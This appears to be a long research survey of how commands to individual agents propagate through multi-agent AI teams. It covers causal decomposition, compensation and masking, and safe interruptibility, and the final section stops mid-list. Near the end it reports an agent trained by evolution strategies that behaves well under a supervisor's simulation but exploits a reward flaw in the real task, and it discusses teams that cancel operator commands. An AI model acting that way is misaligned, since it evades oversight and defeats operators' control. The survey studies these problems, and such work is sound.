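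More links between agents tended to help or make no difference when the action that attracted each agent was also good for the group, and tended to hurt when it was not. In one game, each of ten agents could keep its money or put it in a common pot, which was multiplied by five and divided equally among them. Each unit contributed therefore returned half a unit to the giver and five units to the group as a whole. The group did best with no links, because agents that could see one another mainly copied low contributions.

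In five of the games, agents moved towards the actions they observed. The exception was a game about visiting a bar that is only pleasant when it isn't crowded, where agents moved away from what they saw others do. If an operator commanded one agent to visit the bar every night, the agents that could see it would probably go less often.

Ilami and Heydari also rearranged the links while keeping their number at about 40. The arrangement mattered mainly in the three games where private and group interests conflicted. In all three, the worst arrangement was two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge, with which the group did 13% to 33% worse than with the best arrangement. They suggest that each cluster settled into its own bad habit and saw too little of the other to correct it. In a team like that, a command to agents in one cluster might be slow to reach the other, though they did not test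 this.

All of these results come from one small model, and only one game involved crowding. Better models may not copy low contributions as readily. Still, the experiment shows that an operator cannot assume more visibility will make a team easier to steer towards a good outcome.

### Tasks with a right answer

An agent has little reason to reject what the others say about opinions and conventions, but it can check their reasoning when a question has a right answer. Minegishi and colleagues cite work by Batu El and colleagues in which agents with the correct answer had the most influence on the rest. They also cite a study in which mixed teams outperformed their strongest member when correct reasoning was easy to recognise. When it was hard to recognise, plausible but wrong reasoning displaced it.

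Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, tested whether a leader can improve a team's answers. Three agents first answered a question independently. A controller could then tell them to revise their answers, explore other lines of reasoning or accept what they had. The controller directed all three agents rather than only some of them, but the results still show how such orders affect answers the agents have already formed.

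Kwak based three controllers on theories of human leadership. The transactional one checks answers against a standard and accepts those that pass. The transformational one sets a shared goal and gives each agent a different line to explore. The situational one reopens the discussion when the agents disagree and otherwise closes it. Kwak ran each controller with three models on four sets of questions, for 36 results, and scored the answers against reference answers.

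Only two of the 36 improved significantly on the majority vote taken before any discussion. Both came from Llama 4 Scout on questions about social norms, where accuracy reached 51.3% with the situational controller and 48.3% with the transformational one, compared with 43.3% when the same agents discussed the questions without a leader. This task is the closest to a matter of opinion, because its reference answers are judgements about what people consider acceptable.

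The transactional controller almost always ended with the answer that had won the first vote. On a set of questions about the most likely explanation for an event, it did so every time with all three models, so it never corrected a wrong majority. Discussion without a leader corrected between 13% and 29% of the wrong majorities on the same questions. An order to accept an answer is easy for agents to follow, but it also keeps any mistake the team has already made.

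Kwak concludes that a leader helps only if the first vote is unreliable, the agents can find a better answer, and they would not find it by talking among themselves. There is broad evidence that leaders don't help when these conditions aren't met, but the evidence that they help when the conditions are met comes from one model on one task. The timing of the orders also mattered in that case. The gain disappeared when Kwak used random switching instead of the situational controller's rule for reopening the discussion.

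## Separating a command's own effect from its effect through other agents

Suppose an AI recommends treatment C for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinician can override the AI but accepts the recommendation, and the patient dies. If the AI had recommended treatment E, the patient would have lived. This doesn't show that E is the better treatment, because the clinician might have rejected E and given something else that worked.

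*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to separate an action's direct effect from its effect through other agents' reactions. An operator who commands one member of a team needs to make the same distinction. In Liu and colleagues' Hanabi experiments, for example, either the guided player or its partner could have earned the extra points, and no one could tell which from the team's score alone.

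### The total effect

The method starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that define each variable in terms of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything the equation leaves out. The patient's next state depends on the current state, the treatment and a noise term. The clinician's decision depends on the patient's state, the AI's recommendation and a separate noise term. Once all the noise terms have values, only one course of events is possible.

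To find out what would have happened after a recommendation of E, we work out which noise values fit the recorded events, replace the recommendation with E, and run the equations forward with the same noise. The clinician and the patient's condition then respond to the change. Many combinations of noise usually fit, so Triantafyllou and colleagues draw 100 of them and average the results. The total effect on survival is

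total effect = P(survival if the AI had recommended E, given what happened) − P(survival, given what happened)

The patient died, so the last term is 0. If the patient survives in 80 of the 100 reruns, the total effect is 0.8. Keeping the noise makes this estimate specific to this patient. A treatment that saves 70% of patients in general may save a smaller share of those who would die under C.

### The part that runs through other agents

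The agent-specific effect requires three versions of events, all with the same noise. In the actual run, the AI recommends C. In the changed run, it recommends E and everyone responds. In the mixed run, the AI makes the same recommendations as in the actual run, but the clinician takes the same action at every step as in the changed run. The clinician-specific effect is the probability of survival in the mixed run minus that in the actual run. The same definition works for any group of agents, where the group acts as in the changed run and all other agents act as in the actual run.

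Suppose the clinician ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over only when the patient is critical. After C, the patient looks stable on the second day, so the clinician leaves the AI in charge and the patient dies. After E, the patient becomes critical, and the clinician takes over and orders a drug that works. In the mixed run, the patient receives C and then the drug. If the drug still works, the clinician-specific effect is 1, and recommending E would have helped only by causing the clinician to take over.

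The usual tool for such questions is the path-specific effect, which is the effect a change has when it can pass along only some of the arrows in a causal diagram. To isolate the route through the clinician, we might block the arrow from the AI's first recommendation to the patient and hold the AI's later recommendations at their actual values. With this clinician, the resulting effect is always 0, because they react only to the patient becoming critical, not to the recommendation itself, and the patient never becomes critical when the arrow is blocked.

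Unblocking that arrow gives a wrong answer for a clinician who never overrides the AI. If E cures the patient, the path-specific effect includes the cure as part of the clinician's effect, even though the clinician did nothing differently. The agent-specific effect is correctly 0, because in the mixed run the patient gets C and the clinician again does nothing. A path-specific effect compares only two versions of events, so it cannot measure how the clinician's reactions to a patient treated with E would affect a patient treated with C.

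### Splitting the total effect

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, go on to explain the whole of a total effect. Their mixed run keeps the original action, but every agent afterwards acts as it would have done after the change. If Y is the expected outcome of each run, then

total agent-specific effect = Y(mixed) − Y(actual)

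reverse state-specific effect = Y(mixed) − Y(changed)

The total agent-specific effect is what the agents' reactions would achieve without the change that prompted them. The reverse state-specific effect is what we would gain or lose by starting from the changed run and removing the action's own influence on the environment, while leaving the agents' reactions in place. Subtracting one from the other cancels Y(mixed) and gives the decomposition theorem:

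total effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

In one simulated case, a sepsis patient received antibiotics and mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment later failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI and replaced ventilation with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. In the mixed run, the patient still gets ventilation at step 10, but the clinician and the AI then act as they would have done after the override. Treatment then succeeds with probability 0.374. The total agent-specific effect is 0.374, and the reverse state-specific effect is 0.374 − 0.82 = −0.446. Subtracting the second from the first gives the full benefit, 0.374 − (−0.446) = 0.82. By this measure, about 46% of the benefit comes through later decisions and 54% through the patient's condition.

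### A grid world with a language-model planner

Triantafyllou and colleagues also built a grid world where a language model, the planner, instructs two actors trained by reinforcement learning. The actors fetch coloured objects and deliver them to points of the same colour. On the way they cross coloured cells that impose random penalties, and the penalties are much lower if the actor's object matches the cell's colour. In the actual run, both actors deliver pink objects. The researchers then made one actor disobey the planner and pick up a green object instead. The planner responded by sending that actor to the green delivery point, through green cells instead of pink ones.

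The team earned 183.2 in the actual run and 199.0 in one sampled run with the green object. The published penalties are enough to work out the two remaining combinations, if we leave the delivery rewards alone and change only the penalties, as Triantafyllou and colleagues do:

| | Actor takes the pink route | Actor takes the green route |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalties as if carrying pink** | 183.2 (actual) | 64.0 (mixed) |
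| **Penalties as if carrying green** | 3.2 | 199.0 (changed) |

The total effect in this sample is a modest gain of 15.8 because two large effects nearly cancel. The agents' part is 64.0 − 183.2 = −119.2, and the reverse state-specific effect, which is subtracted from it, is 64.0 − 199.0 = −135.

The ordinary state-specific effect, given by the remaining corner, changes the object but holds all later actions at their actual values. It is 3.2 − 183.2 = −180. Adding it to the agents' part gives −299.2, far from 15.8. A pink or green object is a handicap on the route of the other color, so changing only the object or only the later actions does harm, while changing both helps. The theorem uses the reverse effect because the ordinary one does not account for this interaction.

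But we could also do the same calculation from the opposite starting point, counting −180 as the state-specific effect and assigning the remaining 195.8 to the agents' reactions. The agents' part would then be large and positive instead of large and negative. The data give no reason to prefer either split. The 46% in the sepsis case also depends on which part is measured first, so an operator would do well to calculate both versions before relying on either.

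### Dividing the agents' part

When several agents react, their separate effects need not add up to the effect of all of them reacting together. In the sepsis simulations, the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects missed the total by up to 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. If E(S) is the agent-specific effect through a group S, agent j's share is

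φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ E(S with j added) − E(S) ]

where n is the number of agents, |S| is the size of the group, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out j. This amounts to letting the agents react one at a time, in every possible order, and giving each the average change it makes when its turn comes. Suppose the effect is 0.1 through the AI alone, 0.2 through the clinician alone and 0.5 through both. The AI adds 0.1 if it goes first and 0.3 if it goes second, so its share is 0.2. The clinician adds 0.2 or 0.4, for a share of 0.3.

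The shares always add up to the total. An agent that never changes the effect gets nothing, and agents that make the same difference to every group get equal shares. An agent's share depends only on the differences it makes, and never falls when those differences grow. The Shapley value is the only rule with all these properties. In the vasopressor case, it assigns about 0.217 of the 0.374 to the AI's later responses and 0.157 to the clinician's.

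In the grid world, the actor that disobeyed gets all of the agents' part of the effect. The other actor gets nothing because it didn't react. The planner did react, but it also gets nothing because its instructions affect the world only through the actors. This result is questionable for tracing a command through a team, because the actor took the green route on the planner's new instruction. In a team of language-model agents, a member that only passes messages on could score zero even if the command would have had no effect without it.

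The split between direct and indirect effects also depends on which agent receives the command. In a further experiment, Triantafyllou and colleagues changed the planner's instruction instead, and the same actor obediently picked up the green object. The total effect was the same, but all of it now came through the agents, because an instruction, unlike an actor's choice of object, cannot change a penalty by itself.

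Computing exact shares requires evaluating every group of agents. There are three groups for two agents and over a million for 20, although sampling can reduce the work.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use a different method to divide the environment's part of the effect among states. Each state's share is proportional to how much knowing the noise at that step would reduce uncertainty about the reverse state-specific effect. In the vasopressor case, the state at step 13 received nearly all of the environment's part. Across 437 actions in the sepsis simulations, a few states usually received most of it. These shares show where an outcome is hard to predict, which may not be where the action mattered most. The method cannot divide the effect if nothing in the environment or the agents' behaviour is random.

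### How much runs through the clinician

The sepsis experiments in *Agent-Specific Effects* pair a simulated clinician with a simulated AI for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation, and the clinician accepts it or substitutes another. They evaluate treatments slightly differently because the AI was trained on a simulator that exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics and understated that of vasopressors. A trust setting determines how often the clinician overrides the AI, from always at 0 to never at 1.

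The researchers took 100 failed treatments at each level of trust and found 9,197 single actions, by the AI or the clinician, that would probably have prevented the failure (a total effect of at least 0.8). At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's actions in this set had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, the clinician's changed behaviour would probably have saved the patient even if the AI had recommended exactly what it did.

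That figure describes actions chosen because they would have made a large difference, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a typical recommendation. The clinician was also simulated, with the same readiness to override in every state. A real clinician would presumably override more often when a recommendation looked wrong. Still, the average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached 0 when the clinician accepted every recommendation, as it should. The path-specific measure stayed above 0 even then. A later run with 8,728 actions showed the same pattern in the Shapley shares.

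### Why data cannot settle the question

A medical record shows what happened to a patient after one treatment, but not what would have happened after another treatment if all the chance factors had been the same. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients die under treatment C and 30 die under treatment E. If the 30 who die under E would all also die under C, E would save half of the 60. If those 30 would all survive under C, E would save all 60. The chance that E would have saved a patient who died under C could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and even a perfect randomised trial would not narrow that range.

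Agent-specific effects are even harder to determine. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that neither records nor experiments can in general determine even the average effect over all patients, unless the outcome is the very next state. This is because the mixed run combines a patient's condition after C with a clinician's reactions to that patient's condition after E, and no real patient is ever in both conditions.

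Assuming noise monotonicity gives a single answer. Under this assumption, each variable's possible values can be ordered, such as death before survival, so that more noise never moves the result to an earlier value, whatever the circumstances. For example, if the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a patient given treatment C dies when it is below 0.6, and a patient given treatment E dies when it is below 0.3. A patient who died under C must have had noise below 0.6. Half of that range is above 0.3, so E would have saved the patient with probability 0.5.

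The assumption is harder to justify for a variable with more than two values. Eight treatments have no natural order, and different orders can give different answers. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a noise-monotonic model can reproduce the observed probabilities under any order, so data cannot identify the right one.

The researchers measured the error caused by assuming the wrong order for the moves, using a simulation whose true causal model they knew. Six agents cross a graph, moving up, down or straight ahead at each step, and succeed if two reach each of three exits. Each agent has its own rate of random moves, from 5% to 30%. From 500 failed runs, the researchers took 854 alternative actions with total effects of at least 0.75 and calculated the effect through every combination of the other five agents. Misjudging the rates of random moves by up to 5 percentage points caused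 little error, especially where the true effect was small. Assuming the wrong order could cause large errors, but the error was fairly low when the order was exactly reversed. We should expect this because reversing an order flips the ranges of noise end to end without changing how they overlap.

Nobody knows the right order for the sepsis simulator. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated those experiments with five random sets of orders and found the same trends with trust. That is good evidence for the trends, but an individual patient's score could still change considerably with the order, even if the averages stayed much the same.

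### Bounds and reruns

We can calculate the range of answers that all plausible causal models allow instead of picking one model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives a small example in which two outcomes have ordinary probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but the counterfactual probability of each could be anything from 0 to 1. Two fairly mild assumptions narrow both ranges to single values. One is that observing an outcome never makes it less likely in the counterfactual case. Under these assumptions, the average range was 0.14 wide in a sepsis simulator, 0.08 in a more predictable grid world, and 0.55 in a less predictable one.

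These ranges assume that the ordinary probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for errors in estimating them from records. In a grid world where the true expected return was 333, its average bounds were 183 and 398 with 10,000 recorded runs, and 241 and 389 with a million. Even with the probabilities known exactly, the range would have been 249 to 387, so data beyond a million runs would hardly have helped. Both papers deal with a single decision-maker, and their bounds would need extending to cover agent-specific effects. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using bounds for such effects, although the shares might then no longer add up to the total effect.

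Software agents have the advantage that an operator can rerun them. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) surveys methods that delete or replace one event in a language-model agent's record, rerun everything after it and compare the results. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in multi-agent systems, defines two effects that can be measured this way. The systemic effect of an event is the change in the probability of harm when the investigator removes the event and lets all the other agents react. The contingent effect is the change when the investigator removes the event but holds chosen other events at their recorded values. If those events include everything the other agents did, the contingent effect excludes their reactions, much as the state-specific effect does.

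*HANSARD* calls for recording the random seeds, model versions and tool responses so that a rerun can reproduce the original conditions. Where exact reproduction is impossible, it averages over repeated reruns, which estimates what tends to happen after a change instead of what would have happened on that occasion. Recording the seed does not fully solve the problem, because once a changed message alters the probabilities of a model's next words, the same random number may select a different word. Which word it selects depends on how the software converts random numbers into words, so two programs with identical probabilities could give different answers about the same incident.

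## Compensation: when the rest of the team cancels a command

In the grid world with the planner and two actors, two large effects nearly cancelled because of one particular set of penalties. But a team can cancel commands routinely if its members share a target and work harder whenever a teammate falls behind.

Suppose three delivery robots, A, B and C, have a joint target of 12 parcels an hour. Each normally delivers 4 but could deliver 6. When the operator stops A, the other two detect that the team is behind and speed up to 6 each, so output stays at 12.

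B and C have compensated for the command, and the unchanged output masks its effect. Compensation and masking can each happen without the other. If the operator stops both A and B, C compensates by delivering 2 more parcels, but output still falls to 6, so the effect is obvious. If the operator sends A by a longer route that drains its battery faster, and A still delivers 4 parcels, the parcel count masks the change even though B and C had no shortfall to make up.

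Computer engineers use "masking" for the repair and the unchanged result together. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) apply the term to protocols that resend lost data and to routing around failed links. They treat masking as the goal, but an operator who wants to know what a command did has to distinguish the repair from the unchanged result.

### What an unchanged total can mean

The total can stay at 12 for other reasons, and other agents' reactions can also worsen a loss. The table shows hourly deliveries before and after the operator orders A to stop.

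| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compensation** | 4 → 0 | 4 → 6 | 4 → 6 | 12 → 12 |
| **Disobedience** | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 12 → 12 |
| **Redundancy** | 0 → 0 | 6 → 6 | 6 → 6 | 12 → 12 |
| **Amplification** | 4 → 0 | 4 → 3 | 4 → 3 | 12 → 6 |

In disobedience, A ignores the order. In redundancy, A was driving around empty and the team never needed it. Amplification could happen if A stops in the middle of a crossing and delays the other two. Compensation and redundancy produce identical figures after the command, so the operator also needs to know what each robot was doing beforehand. Engineers also use "redundancy" to mean spare capacity. B and C can compensate only because they have spare capacity, but a team can have it and fail to use it.

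If we treat A's work over the hour as a single action, the decomposition theorem separates the effect of the robots' reaction from the effect of the stop itself. In the mixed run, A delivers its usual 4 while B and C deliver 6 each, for a total of 16. The agents' part is 16 − 12 = +4 and the reverse state-specific effect is also 16 − 12 = +4, so their difference, the total effect, is 0.

This works only if at least 16 parcels arrive each hour. If only 12 arrive, the mixed run also ends at 12, both parts are 0, and the calculation shows no compensation. Measuring in the opposite order avoids this problem, which is another reason to calculate both versions. Stopping A while holding B and C at 4 gives 8, so the stop reduces deliveries by 4 and the reaction restores them.

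### From "no change" to "no effect"

It is tempting to argue that team output did not change, so the command did nothing. The argument needs at least four premises:

1. A carried out the command.
2. The measurements were precise enough to detect a change in output.
3. Output would have stayed at 12 without the command.
4. If the command had changed what any robot did, output would have changed.

We can settle the first premise by checking A's own log. The second fails if hourly output varies too much for a few hours of data to reveal a loss of one parcel. The third could fail if someone reopened an aisle in the same hour. B and C would then have sped up even if A had kept working, and the team would have delivered 16. Stopping A in randomly chosen hours and comparing those hours with the rest would guard against that.

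The fourth premise is false in the parcel example even when the other three are true. Better measurements of output don't help, because they only make it more certain that output stayed the same.

The first three premises do support a narrower conclusion, that the command had no total effect on output under those conditions. An operator who cares only about today's parcels needs nothing more. But it doesn't follow that A contributes nothing, that B and C behaved as usual, or that stopping another robot would be harmless. Stopping A alone costs nothing and stopping B alone costs nothing, yet stopping both costs 6 parcels. In general, if n robots can each deliver c parcels towards a target of T, stopping k of them costs

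loss = max(0, T − c(n − k))

With these robots, the loss is 0 for one stop, 6 for two and 12 for three.

### Feedback and cancelling paths

Many methods of causal inference assume faithfulness, which is much like the fourth premise. Faithfulness rules out causation without correlation, except where the causal diagram implies that the correlation is zero. Two causal paths could violate it by cancelling exactly, but this would normally take a coincidence that any small change would upset. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that control systems, which act to hold some quantity at a set value as a thermostat does, violate faithfulness without any such coincidence.

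The parcel team is a control system too. Let P be the team's output, D the deliveries A makes and O the combined deliveries of B and C. The simplest rule for B and C is

dO/dt = k(12 − P), where P = O + D

B and C speed up when output is below 12 and slow down when it is above. Output settles at 12, and O settles at 12 − D. The constant k sets how quickly they respond, but any positive k gives the same final output.

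Kennaway simulated a controller of this form for 1,000 seconds under a randomly varying disturbance. Although the disturbance acted directly on the controlled quantity, the correlation between them was 0.043, too small to distinguish from zero. Its correlation with the controller's output, which it affected only indirectly, was −0.999. Likewise, if an operator repeatedly changed A's speed, the changes would barely correlate with the team's output but would correlate almost perfectly with the work of B and C.

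Control engineers face this problem when they look for faults. In *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops*, Sconyers, Lee and colleagues (2013) simulated a hovercraft travelling through five waypoints and recorded its motor commands. They then replayed the commands with 20% less thrust from the left motor. The craft missed its waypoints without feedback, which made the fault obvious, but feedback kept it on course and hid the fault. They warn that a hidden fault can delay the discovery of a failing part, waste fuel and eventually lead to loss of control. They propose estimating the condition of the motor itself instead of judging it by the craft's course.

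### A test for lazy agents

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) uses team reward to find lazy agents, whose actions do not help to increase it. Each agent's network estimates readable facts, such as the agent's position and its teammate's, and then chooses an action from those estimates alone. To test an agent, Grupen overwrites its estimates about itself and concludes that it is lazy if the team's reward doesn't fall.

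In this test, the agent stays where it is and keeps acting, but on false information about itself. Grupen tried it on pairs of simulated cooks that put tomatoes in a pot and deliver soup. Reward fell sharply when both cooks were contributing, and slightly when only one was productive but the two shared a workspace. It did not fall when the cook given false information was one that never moved.

That last result is convincing because there is separate evidence that the cook stood still. Without it, the conclusion would rest on reward alone and depend on the false fourth premise. If the same test confused robot A so badly that it delivered nothing, B and C would cover for it, and the test would classify a robot that normally delivers a third of the parcels as lazy. Something similar could happen with two cooks who take turns at one pot. Their policies are fixed during the test, but a fixed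 policy can still respond to an empty pot, so if one cook stopped, the other might use the pot twice as often. Grupen does not report such a case. The published classifications may all be correct, but the test alone cannot prove that they are.

The test can also make a lazy agent look useful. A cook with a false idea of its own position may wander into its partner's path, which could explain the small drop in the shared workspace. Unfamiliar inputs could also cause erratic behaviour. Grupen checked for this by comparing familiar and unfamiliar values, but only for the estimate of a teammate's orientation.

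A companion test overwrites each agent's estimates about its teammate. If reward doesn't drop much, Grupen infers that the two are working independently. But in a kitchen with ingredients and tools on both sides, two cooks might normally work together and only start working separately, each in their own half, when they lose track of each other. In a kitchen with an impassable divider, the cooks can't work separately because they have to pass items across, and reward dropped to almost zero for every trained pair.

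Counting what each cook does would help to resolve these doubts, and biologists have run a comparable experiment on ants. In *Who needs ‘lazy’ workers?*, Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus (2017) painted the workers in 20 colonies to track each one on film, then removed a fifth of each colony. In the five colonies that lost their most active workers, average activity a week later did not differ significantly from before, and previously inactive ants were now working. Someone who measured only average activity would have thought the busiest fifth dispensable. When colonies lost their most inactive workers instead, no other ants became inactive to replace them.

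The average also overstates the recovery. The removed fifth of the ants had spent 42% of their time on tasks, against 18% for the whole colony, so they were doing nearly half the work. If the remaining ants then averaged 18%, the colony was doing about 80% of its former work, up from about 53% immediately after the removal. With only five colonies, the lack of a significant difference is also fairly weak evidence that even the average fully recovered. *Explaining workers' inactivity in social colonies from first principles* describes a mathematical model in which a colony that loses active workers quickly returns to its earlier proportions of active and inactive workers, provided the disturbance is within limits.

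### Do trained agents compensate?

An early result suggested that trained teams could be very bad at compensating for a disrupted member. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) altered what one of five allied units observed in the strategy game StarCraft II. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. The other four units kept the policies they had learned and could not make up the loss.

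Lin and colleagues had chosen the disturbance to do as much harm as possible. The unit typically hid until its team was almost defeated, and it sometimes lured teammates away. But when they made the unit act at random, the team still earned only 11.1 and won 3.4% of its games. These totals don't show whether the other units offset part of the damage, but any compensation fell far short.

Training can make a team better at compensating for a faulty agent. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026) add a program that learns which agent to make malfunction and when. Another program chooses the faulty agent's actions, either at random or to do the most damage, while the other agents learn to get as much reward as they can despite the malfunction. The first program receives a penalty for each malfunction, so it learns to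 save them for when they do the most harm. Mguni and colleagues warn that a team trained under constant malfunctions becomes too cautious.

In a foraging game where agents often have to combine their strength to collect food, this training raised one algorithm's reward under malfunctions from 0.65 to 0.94. Another algorithm reached 0.94 without it, so some teams already tolerate faults fairly well. In StarCraft battles with three units, the second algorithm's reward rose from 2.57 to 5.57, but there were only three training runs and their results varied widely. With eight units, neither algorithm gained as much as 10%.

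A higher reward does not prove that the other agents took over the faulty one's work. They may have learned to depend on it less or to keep out of its way. Keeping out of its way seems likely in a traffic game where the training reduced collisions.

Teams of language models provide better evidence of the extra work, because Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted it in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*. They gave 13 models 1,000 problems in which a main agent has to question colleagues who hold private records, then decide whether any of three candidates qualifies and calculate a figure. In the faulty versions, one colleague misses the first request, leaves out a necessary detail, or gives a plausible answer about the wrong place, period or measure.

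When a colleague missed the request, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy only fell from 98.7% to 97.4%. But the average number of rounds it took rose from 2.18 to 4.97, and about half of the increase was waiting. Anyone who checked only the answers would have missed most of the fault's effect. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' water-network example, the finished delivery didn't show the wasted repair work.

Answers about the wrong context were much harder to handle. Every model lost accuracy, from 6.0 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 to 78.8 for Gemma 4 31B. GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 45.8% and asked no corrective questions in more than half of its runs. A model that can easily replace a missing answer may not detect a wrong one, so compensation for one kind of fault poorly predicts compensation for another.

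Combined faults also did more harm than their separate effects predicted. When three colleagues each failed in a different way, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 19.6% of the problems correctly. If each fault had independently spoiled the same share of problems as it did alone, we would expect about 35%. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 45.2% correctly, against an expected 66%.

### Does robustness make a team harder to steer?

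None of these studies gave an operator's commands to a team trained to tolerate faults, so we can only infer how such a team would respond. In Mguni and colleagues' training, a malfunction replaces one agent's actions while the others continue to choose their own. An operator's command also replaces an agent's actions, and the other agents may be unable to tell it from a malfunction. A team that has learned to protect its reward from malfunctions will therefore probably offset some commands that lower the reward.

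Compensation can help or hinder the operator. If A is in the way of a repair crew, the operator wants A to stop and the parcels to keep arriving, so compensation is useful. If the operator stops A to relieve an overloaded packing station, B and C defeat the purpose by speeding up. A obeys in both cases, but the flow of parcels is hard to control. Robustness arguably also makes teams easier to steer, because an operator can hardly command anyone in a team like Lin and colleagues', which collapses when one member behaves unexpectedly.

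A team that resists commands to one member might still respond to a change of target. In another of Kennaway's simulations, where both the target and the disturbance varied, the controlled quantity had a correlation of 0.998 with the target and −0.031 with the disturbance. If the operator lowered the parcel target to 8 and then stopped A, agents B and C would carry on at 4 each. But an operator with only partial control may have no access to the target that B and C use, and agents trained on a reward may not have an adjustable target.

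Researchers could test the inference directly by training one team with malfunctions and another without, then giving both the same reward-lowering command. The team trained with malfunctions should offset more of the command's direct effect.

### Measures that reveal masking

The most direct remedy is to record each agent's work before and after a command. The operator can then estimate how much of the direct loss the others made up:

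share offset = 1 − (loss in team output ÷ direct loss)

Stopping A directly removes 4 parcels, but the team's total does not fall, so B and C offset 100% of the loss. Stopping A and B directly removes 8 parcels and the total falls by 6, so C offsets 25%. Workload should also include effort that does not appear in the output, such as distance travelled, battery use, messages and waiting. Huang and colleagues counted rounds to find the hidden effort caused by a missed reply.

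The team's output also depends on how quickly B and C react. If they take ten minutes, the team delivers 8 parcels an hour during that time and falls two-thirds of a parcel behind. The dip could show up in a minute-by-minute record, but in a daily total it would probably be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Measuring the team's spare capacity reveals an effect of the command that has not appeared yet. The team can deliver up to 18 parcels an hour with all three robots working and 12 with A stopped, so the command uses up the whole reserve of 6. Temporarily raising the target to 15 would expose this, because the full team could meet it and the reduced team could not. The test pushes the robots to their limits, so it would be safest to run it in a simulation or during a quiet hour.

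Paired commands show whether one agent's contribution depends on another's being available. The operator measures output with no command, with each robot stopped alone and with both stopped, then calculates

interaction = Y(both) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(neither)

For the parcel team, this is 6 − 12 − 12 + 12 = −6. If the robots delivered 4 each and never compensated, it would be 4 − 8 − 8 + 12 = 0. Testing pairs is not always enough. If each robot could deliver 12 parcels an hour, stopping any two would leave output at 12, and only stopping all three would reduce it. A team of 20 has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so it makes sense to measure spare capacity first and use it to estimate how many agents to stop at once.

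## When agents learn from repeated overrides of a teammate

Robots B and C sped up when the operator stopped robot A, but they were following the same rule as before. If the operator stops A every afternoon while the robots are still learning, B and C may learn a different rule and keep following it on days when nobody stops A. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) looks for ways to prevent this.

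In their example, two self-driving cars are on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn from a reward for arriving quickly and a penalty for getting too close to the car in front. Without human intervention, they learn to drive fast with a large gap between them. But Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car therefore earns more by following too closely and accepting a small penalty than by keeping its distance. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he is afraid to brake because Bob's car is too close.

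Adam's brake still works, and nobody has ever overridden Bob's car, which learned its bad habit entirely from overrides of the car in front. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a malicious Adam could produce such habits on purpose, which would make him a teacher in the sense used earlier.

### Safe interruptibility for one learner

Orseau and Armstrong had already studied the problem for a single agent in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward. The reward for going outside averages 0.5, less than for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though the operator still wants the boxes brought in.

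An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best with no further overrides. To achieve this, Orseau and Armstrong first make the override replace the robot's action instead of moving the robot. When the operator forces the robot to return empty-handed, the robot records the return as its own action, with a reward of 0. The learning rule must then not count that 0 against the decision to go outside.

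Q-learning already does this. It values going outside by the best action available there, which is to carry a box. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the robot actually took next, so forcing the robot back inside lowers the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by replacing that action with one drawn from the robot's own policy.

They did not know whether methods that search directly for a high-scoring policy could be repaired as easily. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found that one such method, evolution strategies, learns to get around overrides. In one test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. The Q-learning agent tried to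 exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor consistently caught it.

Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not solve Adam's problem. The algorithm keeps a learner's own forced actions from distorting what it learns, but Bob's car isn't being forced to do anything. It learns from Adam's braking as it would from any other behavior of the car in front, as Q-learning is meant to do. The single-agent definition also assumes a best policy to converge to, but in a team, each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, which are changing too.

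### A definition for several learners

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore look at each step of learning instead of the final policy. Each agent i keeps a table, Q⁽ⁱ⁾, of the total future reward it expects from each action in each state. When the operator issues an override, the agent obeys with probability θ, which rises towards 1 over training. The team has dynamic safe interruptibility if two conditions hold whatever overrides the operator chooses:

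1. For some sequence of θ that tends to 1, the agents try every joint action in every state infinitely often.
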